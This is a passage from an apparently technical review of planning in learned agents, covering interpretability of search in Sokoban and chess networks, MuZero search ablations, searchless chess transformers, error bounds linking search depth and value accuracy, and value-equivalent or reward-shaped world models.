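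The same kernels also remove bad routes. In one 20 × 20 level, a path grew from the target, passed a junction and ended at a wall. The wall produced a negative signal, which travelled back along the path and weakened it, and a different path then grew from the junction. When the researchers forced the signal at the wall to be positive, the network's path went through the wall. They repeated this kind of edit on 512 levels, at places where a path had faded next to a negative signal. The edit prevented the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9 per cent for the short-term ones.

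When two routes compete, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other on the square where the routes split. In a level with two equally good routes, both were visible at first, but a slight difference in strength grew until only one remained. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes remained.

So alternative routes coexist in the network, and it has a mechanism for choosing between them. Evidence from the weights now supports the resemblance to bidirectional search, which previously rested on selected pictures. But it is still doubtful that the network compares whole plans, because it handles each box separately and nothing in the mechanism that the researchers describe scores a complete solution for all four boxes. They also couldn't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another.

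Even for one box, the strength of a route is a poor estimate of future reward. The researchers gave the network two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in. The network chose the longer one because its signal was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, the network chose the shorter. A planner that added up rewards would have chosen the shorter route both times, since each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The network normally starts with neither route drawn, so the shorter one usually connects first, and choosing the stronger route works well.

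The learned mechanism also has a limited range. Taufeeque and colleagues found earlier that the network solved zigzag levels up to 15 × 15 but failed on larger ones, however many thinking steps it had. The circuit study traced the failures to signals that fade as a path lengthens. Training on 10 × 10 boards had made the signals strong enough for boards of about that size. Multiplying two sets of weights by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 × 25. A conventional search program would not have this problem, though it would need more time on a larger board.

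This account covers one network on one game, and 21 of its 96 channels are still unlabeled. A transformer, which doesn't have to pass information from square to square, might use a quite different method. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban and in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but nobody has traced the weights of those networks in the same detail.

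### Look-ahead in a chess network

The clearest evidence outside Sokoban comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a neural network with MCTS. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its policy network with the search switched off. The network is a transformer with 15 layers that keeps a separate internal state for each of the 64 squares. Its developers trained it to imitate the results of tree searches by an earlier version, so its look-ahead is an example of amortisation. The Sokoban network, by contrast, was trained without a planner.

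Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. They made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced its state at one square with the state from the altered position. If the correct move became much less likely, that square's state had held information that Leela needed.

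One important square was the destination of the third move, the one the player makes after the opponent's reply. Replacing its state in the tenth layer had an average effect large enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. Replacing the states of other squares had much smaller effects, except for the first move's destination and the altered square. The team also found a connection that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting this connection to zero did more damage than removing the other 4,095 connections in the same attention head, the unit that transfers information between squares. A probe could identify the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

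These results show that the network uses a future move to choose the present one, at least in difficult puzzles. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, although the probe's accuracy was low by the seventh. He also reports that disturbing the squares important to one line often made the network choose another line. This suggests that the network represents more than one continuation, but it doesn't establish that the network ranks them by where each one leads, because simple competition between two candidate first moves could have the same effect.

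Look-ahead can also work without determining the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output layers to the state after each earlier layer to see which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which stopping at an earlier layer gave the right answer but the final output was wrong. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The look-ahead mechanism still worked in them, and a probe could decode the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy. The last layers had shifted the choice towards safer moves.

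When the researchers pushed the network's state away from this preference for safety, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. With the same adjustment, the network also solved about a third of another group of puzzles that no layer had solved, but it failed some that it had previously got right. The adjustment probably made the network play more aggressively in general, which helps on puzzles because many require a sacrifice. The full engine could also recover the lost solutions with enough search, so in this case an explicit planner made up for a policy that had found the answer and then dropped it.

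### Words that a language model has yet to write

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and ordinarily has no separate planner. Pal and colleagues (2023) could partly decode later tokens from a model's internal state at earlier positions. Jenner and colleagues point out that the study did not focus on whether these predictions of later tokens affect the token the model writes next. It therefore resembles the probing in the Sokoban work, without the interventions.

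In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque and colleagues cite *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) as evidence that language models represent future tokens in tasks such as writing poetry. They note that its explanations rest on measured causal effects but apply only to the prompt under study, whereas the Sokoban kernels do the same job on every level. A model that represents a later word and uses it to choose the words before it would be holding a plan. To show that the model also searches, researchers would need to find alternatives inside it and a process that compares their outcomes. Language models learn from text whose writers often planned their sentences, so, like Leela, they had the results of planning to imitate.

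## What happens when the planner is made shallower or removed?

A planner doesn't have to look far ahead if the agent can estimate what lies beyond the point where the planner stops. The robot at the fork in the maze could simulate both corridors as far as the exit. Or it could simulate one step into each and look up the value of the square it reaches, which is 0.87 on the left and 0.85 on the right. It turns left either way, because the value function already accounts for the rest of each corridor.

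The same reasoning applies to other tasks. Let V*(s) be the highest return that the agent can expect from state s. If the outcome of each action is certain, then

V*(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ V*(s′)],

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. An agent that knows V* exactly and can predict one step ahead can pick the action that gives this maximum. A deeper search would not find a better one.

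### How depth trades against accuracy

Learned values are never exact. Suppose that an agent has an exact world model, but its value estimates may be wrong by up to e in any state. It considers every sequence of h actions and adds up the discounted rewards along each. It then adds γ^h times the estimated value of the state where the sequence ends. It takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again at the next step. Its loss, compared with perfect play, has a limit:

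1. Discounting shrinks an error of e at the end of a sequence to γ^h · e at the start. The planner's score for each first action is therefore within γ^h · e of that action's true value.
2. At worst, the planner scores the best action too low by γ^h · e and a bad action too high by the same amount. Choosing the bad action then costs up to 2 · γ^h · e.
3. The agent can make such a mistake at every step. A mistake t steps from now counts γ^t as much, and 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − γ).

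The total loss is therefore at most

2 · γ^h · e / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and e = 1, the limit is 18 for one step of lookahead and about 7 for ten steps. A one-step planner could also reach a limit of about 7 if its value error fell from 1 to about 0.39. More accurate values can thus replace depth, and using them takes much less computation when the agent chooses an action. With five actions available at each step, the one-step planner compares 5 sequences and the ten-step planner compares nearly 10 million.

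Extra depth helps less when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, planning ten steps ahead instead of one lowers the limit by only about 9 per cent, from 198 to 181, whereas halving the value error always halves it.

The formula describes the worst case, and real agents often do better. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the ranking of the actions doesn't change and the agent loses nothing. A deep search can also reach the end of a game, where the result is known and there is no value error left. This matters in chess and Go, where agents usually have γ = 1 and the formula gives no finite limit. The formula also assumes that the planner has an exact world model and tries every sequence of actions, but most planners have an inexact model and too little time to try them all.

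### How MuZero searches

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which does the same kind of tree search as AlphaZero but learns its world model instead of being given the rules. One network turns recent observations into a hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third predicts a policy and a value from any hidden state. Training optimizes only the predictions of rewards, values and policies, so a hidden state doesn't have to resemble the real board or screen.

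At each state in the tree, a simulation takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) · [c₁ + log((N(s) + c₂ + 1) / c₂)].

The symbols mean the same as in the earlier formula for Monte Carlo tree search. The expression in square brackets replaces the constant c and grows slowly with the number of visits. Schrittwieser and colleagues set c₁ to 1.25 and c₂ to 19,652, so the expression is still about 1.25 after 50 simulations. MuZero also uses the lowest and highest values in the tree to rescale Q to between 0 and 1, so the same constants work in games with very different scores.

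The search depends heavily on the policy prior, P(s, a). Suppose the policy gives an action a probability of 0.01 and the first 49 simulations have not tried it. Its exploration bonus is then 1.25 × 0.01 × 7, or about 0.09. If another action has a Q of 0.6, the search will probably never try the low-prior action.

When a simulation reaches a new state l steps below the root, MuZero multiplies the predicted value by γ^l, the same factor that shrinks value errors in the bound. MuZero also uses the search results to train its policy and value function. The policy's target is the share of simulations that took each action at the root. The value function's target combines real rewards from the next few steps with the search's estimate of the value after them.

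### Removing search from training and from play

MuZero uses search to choose actions while it gathers training data, to produce training targets, and to choose actions when it plays for its final score. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents that used search for only some of these purposes. They used eight tasks:

- the Atari games Hero and Ms. Pacman
- Minipacman, a small version of Pac-Man with randomly generated mazes
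- Sokoban
- Go on a 9 × 9 board, against a program of strong amateur standard
- three simulated control tasks, in which the agent swings up a double pendulum (Acrobot), makes a cheetah run or makes a humanoid stand up

The full MuZero agent ran 10 to 150 simulations per move, depending on the task. Scores are scaled on each task so that an untrained agent gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

The agent with the least planning looked only one step ahead to produce its training targets and always acted from its policy. Its median score across tasks was 46.7. The agents in the table below used full search somewhere in training but also acted from the policy alone in the final test.

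| Task | Search for both | Search for data only | Search for targets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 100.3 | 109.4 | 91.9 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 | 104.9 | 67.6 |
| Cheetah | 94.8 | 75.7 | 88.8 |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5 | 57.7 | 46.0 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 | 0.0 | 69.4 |
| Humanoid | 87.7 | 86.2 | 77.3 |
| 9 × 9 Go | 55.5 | 34.5 | 48.8 |
| Acrobot | 32.6 | 27.7 | −0.1 |
| Median | 90.3 | 66.7 | 68.5 |

Search raised the median by about 22 points when used for targets, 20 when used for data, and about 44 when used for both. The two benefits seem to add up, and a statistical test found no interaction between them. But results differed greatly between tasks. An agent that used search only to gather data learned nothing in Sokoban, and one that used it only for targets learned nothing in Acrobot. The Acrobot failure was apparently due to a poor world model, since the agent did obtain reward when Hamrick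 and colleagues also trained the model to predict observations.

Allowing search in the final test as well raised the median from 90.3 to 100. Removing search at test time caused the largest drops in Acrobot, where the score fell from 620 to 203, and Go, where the share of games won fell from 72 to 40 per cent. In Sokoban, the share of levels solved fell from 97 to 85 per cent. In a separate test on the seven tasks other than Go, fully trained agents scored 7.4 percentage points higher with search than without it.

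An agent that loses its planner after training keeps about 90 per cent of its performance, while an agent that never had more than one step of lookahead reaches less than half. Putting these medians into the formula for the recovered fraction, with A = 100, B = 90.3 and C = 46.7, gives about −4.5. The result is negative because the experiment involves two different restrictions. Removing search from the final test leaves a policy that has already learned from it, whereas removing search from training prevents the policy from learning from it at all.

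Searching more than in training rarely helped the agent. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the normal number. Errors in the learned model may explain part of this, but even with an exact simulator in its place, the median gain was only about 2 points. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found a similar contrast between games. In Go, MuZero kept improving with searches up to a hundred times as long as those in training. In Atari games, it stopped improving at about 100 simulations per move, and the policy played well without search.

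### Two-step trees and cached values

Hamrick and colleagues also limited the depth of the search tree during training, while keeping the number of simulations the same, and then tested the resulting policy without search. Depth made little difference on most tasks. Deeper trees helped in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman and made agents worse in Minipacman, but a two-step tree gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go.

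Hamrick and colleagues judged whether the two-step agent was "reasonable" in Go by comparing it with an agent that trained with unlimited depth but also played without search. This baseline agent won only 40 per cent of its games, so a policy can come close to it and still be far weaker than full MuZero. Depth also had a more consistent effect in Go than in any other task.

The number of simulations mattered more than their length. Scores rose with more simulations on every task, although on several tasks too many simulations lowered them. Choosing actions carefully deep in the search tree hardly mattered. In one test, agents used MuZero's selection formula only for the first action of each simulation and sampled later actions from the policy. They did about as well as before on every task except Go.

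The value function is the most likely reason two steps can be enough. In Sokoban, its training targets included the real rewards from the next ten moves and an estimate of later rewards. The agent could therefore learn about distant consequences from experience, without simulating many steps ahead. Sokoban may also be a special case, because its world model was a small DRC, a type of recurrent network that can form plans internally. Some of the planning missing from the tree may have happened inside the model.

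People may combine planning and cached values in a similar way. Keramati and colleagues (2016) described human planning as a shallow search completed by cached values, which are estimates learned from past outcomes and usable without simulation. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* models how deep such a search should go. As cached values become more accurate, further planning is less likely to help, so an experienced agent builds a shallower tree and spends less time on it. The model predicts a gradual change from planning to habit, whereas earlier models predicted an abrupt switch. A gradual change is consistent with the bound, since a smaller e allows a smaller h for the same loss.

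### Why breadth-first search made agents worse

A planner can also harm an agent's performance if it uses the value function in the wrong states. Hamrick and colleagues took trained agents and replaced their tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. This planner did not use the policy prior and chose the action leading to the highest estimated value. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, even when the planner used an exact simulator.

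In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try each of the five actions once. The agent then takes the action whose next state has the highest value. It did much worse this way than when it followed its policy without search, although this method would give perfect play if the values were exact.

Hamrick and colleagues blame errors in the value function. The agent learned its values from states it visited while following its policy and search, so it rarely saw the results of moves it rated as bad. Its values for those states can be badly wrong, and a planner that picks the highest value will tend to pick overestimates. Suppose the best move is worth 0.8, which the agent estimates correctly, and four bad moves are worth 0.5 each. If the agent wrongly estimates just one of the bad moves at 0.9, breadth-first search chooses it. Ordinary tree search would seldom try that move, because the policy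 gives it a low probability.

In the bound, e is the value function's largest error in any state that the planner might reach. A policy that steers the search towards familiar states makes e smaller, so removing the policy may also make the planner useless.

For the same reason, planning could not fully make up for a policy and value function trained on too little data. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with an exact simulator helped, especially after training on few mazes, but scores levelled off well below those of agents trained directly on the new type of maze.

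### Chess without search

MuZero's policy is an example of amortisation. Chess is a good test of how far amortisation can replace search, because chess engines are extremely strong and their search is easy to switch off. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) compared two engines with and without search in a tournament, using Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91 per cent.

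| Engine | Policy only | Value function only | 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

An agent with only a value function tries each legal move and evaluates the resulting position, so the middle column shows a one-step planner with an exact model. Planning one step ahead recovers just under a third of what AlphaZero loses without search, and about a fifth of what Leela loses.

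Ruoss and colleagues then trained a transformer to play chess without search. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess engines, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. The transformer learned to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after each move. When it plays, it makes this prediction for every legal move and chooses the move with the highest chance.

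The largest version, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4 per cent of a set of chess puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with search. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so memorisation can't explain the score. In the tournament it was rated 2299, compared with 2711 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data. The network matched much of the playing strength that Stockfish gets from search, but not all of it, and Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether a larger network would close the gap.

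The same network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, but only 2299 against other programs, possibly because it makes occasional tactical mistakes that programs exploit more reliably than people do.

The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Stockfish's evaluations gave every forced win a value of 100 per cent, whether it took three moves or five, so the network could switch between winning plans without completing any. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them were almost certain to win. This is an exception to the rule that one step of lookahead is enough when values are exact. Without discounting, several moves can tie for the best value, and an agent that keeps choosing among them may never collect the reward. Discounting would break the tie by giving quicker wins a higher value.

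Later networks need much less computation. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 191 million parameters on games that Leela had played against itself with 600 search steps per move. They designed the network's internal connections around the geometry of a chessboard. With one pass through the network per move and no lookahead, it was rated 2374, which is 75 points above the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues, and it used less than a fiftieth of the computation. When it evaluated every legal move instead, its rating rose to 2466, but this took about 20 times the computation. So part of the gap between playing with and without search came from the design of the earlier network, and a single step of lookahead still helped.

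Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point out two problems with training a policy to imitate a search. The share of simulations a move received is only a rough guide to how good the move is for a player that won't be searching. The training games also came from a player with search, which reaches different positions from a player without it. They therefore trained the same chess network further through self-play without search. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9 to about 94.9 per cent, but the best version gained only about 17 Elo points. Miłosz and colleagues caution that luck probably inflated this gain, since it was the largest of many results.

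They also trained a version on puzzles alone. It solved 96.8 per cent of the puzzles, more than any other version, but its rating fell by 258 points. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor measure of how much of a search a policy has absorbed. Miłosz and colleagues also doubt the label "grandmaster", which *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) gives to the same network. The evidence for the label comes from fast online games, tournaments between programs, and five wins against one player rated a little over 2100. Nobody has tested these networks in slow games against strong human players.

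Search still helps recent chess models. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that the model ChessLFM gained about 310 Elo points from its own search, although each move took about 30 times as long.

### Did these tasks ever need deep planning?

If a task never needed deep planning, good results from a shallow planner do not show that the rest of the agent compensated. This objection is convincing for Hero and Minipacman, where Hamrick and colleagues found that agents using one-step targets did slightly better than full MuZero. In Minipacman, deeper trees also hurt performance. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that even Sokoban may not need deep planning, and the network that Guez and colleagues reset at every step still solved most ordinary levels. A Sokoban policy that solves 85 per cent of levels without search may therefore have learned little deep planning.

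But on some tasks, an agent may need search during training even if it hardly uses search afterwards. In Ms. Pacman, removing search from the final test lowered the score by 7.5 points, while agents that had search for only one of its two purposes in training lost more than 40. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a version of MuZero on this game without search, using Q-learning, a standard model-free method. It learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. The policy evidently kept something it gained from search during training, although the search need not have been deep.

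Chess problems allow a stricter test, because a forced mate in five moves requires the player to see further than a mate in two. Miłosz and colleagues measured how often the network trained on Leela's games solved such problems before they trained it further:

| Moves to mate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (%) | 99.9 | 98.8 | 92.6 | 77.2 | 58.0 |

Longer problems also require more correct moves in a row, which explains part of the decline, but the first move also appears to be harder to find. After a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If those positions are about as hard as the other mates in four, the network finds the first move of a mate in five about 75 per cent of the time (58.0/77.2), compared with 99 per cent for a mate in two. Further training on self-play raised the score on mates in four to about 81 per cent. In most of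 the newly solved puzzles, the network had already ranked the correct move second or third. The training recovered no correct moves to which the network had given a probability below about 5 per cent.

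## What happens when the world model is too small or wrong?

The chess engines with search in the last section used the exact rules of the game. Most agents have to learn how their environment responds to actions, and the world model they learn may be too small to represent everything, or wrong about situations they have rarely met. How much this affects behaviour depends on the rest of the agent and on the training. Training can focus a small model's capacity on what affects decisions, or shape the model using reward alone. The policy can keep the planner in situations where the model is accurate. But the policy can also exploit the model's errors, and then more planning or training makes the agent worse.

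### Errors that make no difference

In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) worked out which errors in a model are harmless. They started from the calculation that a planner does with the model. For a policy π and a function v that gives each state a value, the calculation is

T_π[v](s) = average of [r(s, a) + γ v(s′)],

where the average covers the actions a that π takes in state s and the next states s′ that may follow. This step is a Bellman update, and repeating it from any starting v leads to the value function of π. A learned model is value equivalent to the environment, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions, if its Bellman updates match the environment's for every policy and function in those sets.

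Suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it turns right, it leaves the maze at once with a reward of 0.5. If it turns left, it gets no reward yet and enters a corridor where a lamp is red or green with equal probability. The corridor has two doors, and both lead out of the maze with a reward of 1. There are four states: the fork, the corridor with a red lamp, the corridor with a green lamp, and outside. With γ = 0.9, turning left is worth

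0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 1) = 0.9.

A smaller model could merge the two corridor states into one, which also has a value of 1. Turning left is then still worth 0.9, and the planner still turns left, although the model can't predict the lamp's colour.

Now suppose only one door gives the reward and the lamp shows which one. A robot that uses the lamp still gets a reward of 1 in the corridor. In the merged model, each door gives the reward only half the time, so the corridor is worth 0.5 and turning left is worth 0.45. The planner therefore turns right and gets 0.5 instead of 0.9. Merging the states was safe in the first maze because the lamp affected neither the value of the corridor nor the choice of door.

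The first maze also shows how much freedom value equivalence leaves the model. With two actions in each state, a full transition model has 24 free numbers, three for each of the eight state-action pairs. Suppose the model must be value equivalent for every policy, but only for functions that give the two corridor states the same value. Then the only free number is the probability of a red lamp after a left turn.

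As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models qualify. For |S| states and |A| actions, Grimm and colleagues proved that m independent policies and k independent functions leave at most

|S| (|S| |A| − mk)

free numbers. When m = |A| and k = |S|, this is zero and only the true model remains. So a model that has to serve every possible purpose has no room for error.

What the model needs to capture also depends on the agent's other parts. If an agent's value function can't distinguish two states, the agent gains nothing from a model that can. Restricting one part can therefore lower the demands on another, so it doesn't always add to the loss in performance.

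Grimm and colleagues tested the idea with models of limited capacity in a four-room maze, the game Catch and a cart-pole task. They gathered data by acting at random, trained one model to predict transitions and another for value equivalence, and then trained a policy with each. In the maze and in Catch, the value-equivalent models led to better policies in every comparison, and the advantage was largest when the models were most restricted. The value-equivalent models also did much better in the cart-pole task.

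### Balancing a pole with a one-unit model

The maze example assumes that somebody knows which differences matter. Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2021), in *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*, let training find them. Their method works as follows:

1. Find the action values Q that are consistent with the model's present predictions.
2. Derive a policy that prefers actions with high Q-values.
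3. Measure how well that policy does in the real environment.
4. Adjust the model's parameters θ to improve the result.

The last step requires knowing how Q changes when θ changes, although there is no explicit formula for Q. It is only the solution of an equation f(θ, Q) = 0. The implicit function theorem supplies the answer:

dQ/dθ = −(∂f/∂Q)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂θ.

Nikishin and colleagues simplified this for neural networks by updating the Q-network only once for each change to the model, dropping the inverse matrix, and measuring success by how well the Q-values fitted real transitions.

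The main test was CartPole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and can score at most 500. The world model had two hidden layers of 1 to 12 units each, compared with 32 units in each layer of the Q-network. The Q-network learned only from the model's predictions of next states and rewards, so it could not have learned a good policy if those predictions had been useless.

Even with one unit per layer, models trained for control let agents learn good policies, while agents using models trained for prediction did much worse. In one run, the agent scored 500 although its model predicted an almost constant cart velocity and unrealistic cart positions. A prediction-trained model of the same size used its capacity to follow the changes in velocity, and its agent scored far lower. The control-trained models predicted the next state with a larger squared error than an untrained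 network did.

Nikishin and colleagues got similar results in a simulated running task and when they added between 16 and 512 random numbers to each observation. The earlier method, which trained a model for value equivalence on a fixed set of policies and random value functions, failed as soon as the observations contained any noise. So an engineer who has to choose the policies and functions in advance may choose badly.

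The paper's error bounds help to explain the advantage. Suppose that the model predicts rewards exactly and that they lie between 0 and r_max. Let ε_p be the largest total difference between the true and predicted probabilities of next states. The error in the best action values is then at most

γ ε_p r_max / (2(1 − γ)²).

If ε is instead the model's largest error in a Bellman update of its own Q-values, the limit is ε / (1 − γ). A model of the first maze that always predicts a green lamp gives green a probability of 1 instead of ½, and red 0 instead of ½, so ε_p = 1. The limit based on ε_p is then 45, although no return in this maze exceeds 1. The limit based on the Bellman error is zero, because both lamp colours have the same value.

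The improvement in these results comes from retraining the restricted part itself, so it is not quite compensation in the sense used so far. The other parts still contribute, because the Q-values determine what the model learns. But a model fitted this closely to one task may be of little use for another. If the lamp later becomes relevant, the agent has to learn about it from scratch.

### A model shaped by reward alone

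In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) trained agents that received the real observation at each step only with probability p. Otherwise, the agent received the output of an internal model, which took the previous observation, real or generated, and the last action as input. The policy had no indication of which observations were real. They trained the policy and the model together to increase real reward, with no training signal for accurate prediction.

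The main task was a harder version of cart-pole, in which the agent has to swing the pole up and then balance it. At p = 10 per cent, the agent saw the real state about once every 10 steps and still solved the task. At 5 per cent, or about once every 20 steps, it succeeded about half the time.

To find out what the models had learned, the researchers trained new policies entirely inside them, then tested these policies on the real task. The most useful models came from agents with p between about 3 and 5 per cent. The new policies could swing the real pole up but balanced it only briefly. In one of the models, the pole came to rest at a tilt. An agent near the balancing point needs only an occasional real observation to correct itself, so training had mainly shaped the model for the swing-up. At higher values of p, the agent could manage without the model, and no useful model formed.

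A 120-unit model formed this way could be better for training new policies than a model of the same size trained to predict the next observation. The advantage disappeared when Freeman and colleagues made the prediction-trained model ten times wider. A better-suited training signal therefore made up for the model's small size, but it was unnecessary when the model was large enough.

The structure of a model can matter more than its size. In a grid world where the agent collects apples and avoids fires, a convolutional model with 1,201 parameters reliably beat a fully connected one with 10,650. The convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, which suits a view that shifts by one square when the agent moves. A typical convolutional model learned to predict the results of moving down and right but not up and left, and this was enough for the agent.

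In a car-racing game, the agent could still drive with 70 per cent of its frames missing. But the researchers had separately trained a network to compress the images, so reward did not shape everything the agent used.

A model trained only on reward doesn't have to learn to predict. It could instead store features of past observations for the policy to decode, as a recurrent network does. Freeman and colleagues usually kept their policies small to discourage this. But in the grid world, agents with fully connected models did almost as well as the others, even though nobody could interpret those models' outputs as predictions. So an agent's success with missing observations doesn't by itself show that it is predicting what it can't see.

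### Keeping the search where the model is accurate

MuZero's world model learns to predict rewards, values and policies, so its training has much in common with value equivalence. According to *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023), *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) made this connection explicit for a simplified version of MuZero's training objective. He, Moerland and colleagues then tested whether trained MuZero models achieve value equivalence in practice.

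The experiments used Cart Pole, the landing task Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout, with 20 or 30 training runs per task. They compared the model's predicted discounted reward for a sequence of actions with the discounted reward in the real environment. The model was accurate over one or two steps but became less accurate over longer sequences, even when the actions came from MuZero's own behaviour. The trained models are therefore not fully value equivalent, even for the policy that produced their training data.

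The model's errors were larger for unfamiliar behaviour. He et al. tried every eight-action sequence in Cart Pole and every four-action sequence in the other tasks, and found larger errors for the sequences MuZero was less likely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits what planning can discover, because a search will pass over a good plan if the model gives it a low value.

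He and colleagues then ran MuZero's search with and without the policy prior, which normally directs simulations towards actions the policy favours. To isolate the contribution of the world model, they removed the value network and estimated each state's value by simulating random actions from it. Without the prior, search with the learned model worked partly in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior and enough simulations, search did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though it gained far less than search with an exact model. In Breakout, extra simulations helped, but search never beat the policy alone.

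In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the prior seems to protect the search from model errors, as well as reducing the number of simulations it needs. Removing the prior did more damage with a learned model than with an exact one, and extra simulations reduced that damage more slowly. If the prior helped only by reducing the number of simulations needed, removing it should do about as much damage with either model, and the damage should shrink as the number of simulations rises. In Breakout, the same comparison gave no evidence that the prior protects against model errors.

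A direct measurement, reported only for Cart Pole, supports the same conclusion. Early in training, simulated paths had smaller value errors when the prior guided the search than when it didn't. The policy made up for a weakness in the model by keeping the planner close to what the model had been trained on.

The complete MuZero agent did substantially better than its policy alone in all three tasks throughout training, including Breakout, so the results without the value network don't describe MuZero as a whole. The value network may supply much of that improvement. The policy prior's protection also has a drawback, because a planner that stays close to familiar behaviour is less likely to find something much better.

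### Shorter plans for less accurate models

An agent can also limit the damage from a wrong model by planning less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) that when an agent estimates its model from data, planning with a shorter horizon can produce a better policy than planning with the horizon used to judge the policy. The discount factor γ sets the horizon, which gets longer as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0, the best action depends only on the immediate reward, so errors about the next state can't affect it. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal under some model, and errors from limited data can lead the planner to choose the wrong one. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat a shorter horizon as a way to limit complexity and avoid overfitting, like fitting a simpler curve to a small sample.

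The same trade-off appears if we extend the earlier bound on search depth to inexact models. Suppose that the value estimate at the end of a plan is wrong by up to e, and that each simulated step adds up to d to the error. The score of an h-step plan is then wrong by at most

γ^h · e + d · (1 + γ + … + γ^(h−1)).

Adding one more step reduces the first term by γ^h · (1 − γ) · e and increases the second by γ^h · d. The longer plan therefore has a lower limit on its error only if

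d < (1 − γ) · e.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a value function error of e = 1, planning further ahead helps as long as each step adds less than 0.1 to the error. If e falls to 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.02. An agent with accurate values therefore has less reason to plan with an unreliable model, and the value function can partly replace the model.

A world model may be accurate in some states and useless in others, so simulating the same number of steps from every state can work poorly. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to estimate how much model error would accumulate from each state, using ordinary value learning with the size of the prediction error in place of the reward. The agent used its world model to compute training targets for its value function, and gave less weight to long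 simulations from states where it expected large errors.

In one test, the world model was perfect in three rooms of a four-room maze and completely wrong in the fourth. Learning diverged when the agent planned with a fixed horizon. An agent that adapted its horizon planned further ahead in the three rooms where the model was accurate and relied on its value estimates in the fourth. It did better than both the fixed-horizon agent and an agent without a model.

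A more recent theoretical paper, *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025), also concluded that a shorter planning horizon might be beneficial, especially when the agent can't observe the full state.

### Policies that exploit the model's errors

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a policy inside a learned model of a game in which monsters shoot fireballs. A setting called the temperature controlled how random the model's predictions were. At a temperature of 0.1, the model was almost deterministic, and its monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Policies trained in it usually reached the perfect score of 2,100 inside the model but did worse than a random policy in the real game.

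*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of this work, compares a policy that exploits the model's errors to a player who finds a bug that gives them unlimited lives. Such a policy can score highly inside the model by reaching states unlike the training data, where the model is wrong. Raising the temperature made the simulated game more random and these policies harder to find. But too much randomness made the game too difficult to learn, so the researchers had to find a suitable temperature by experiment.

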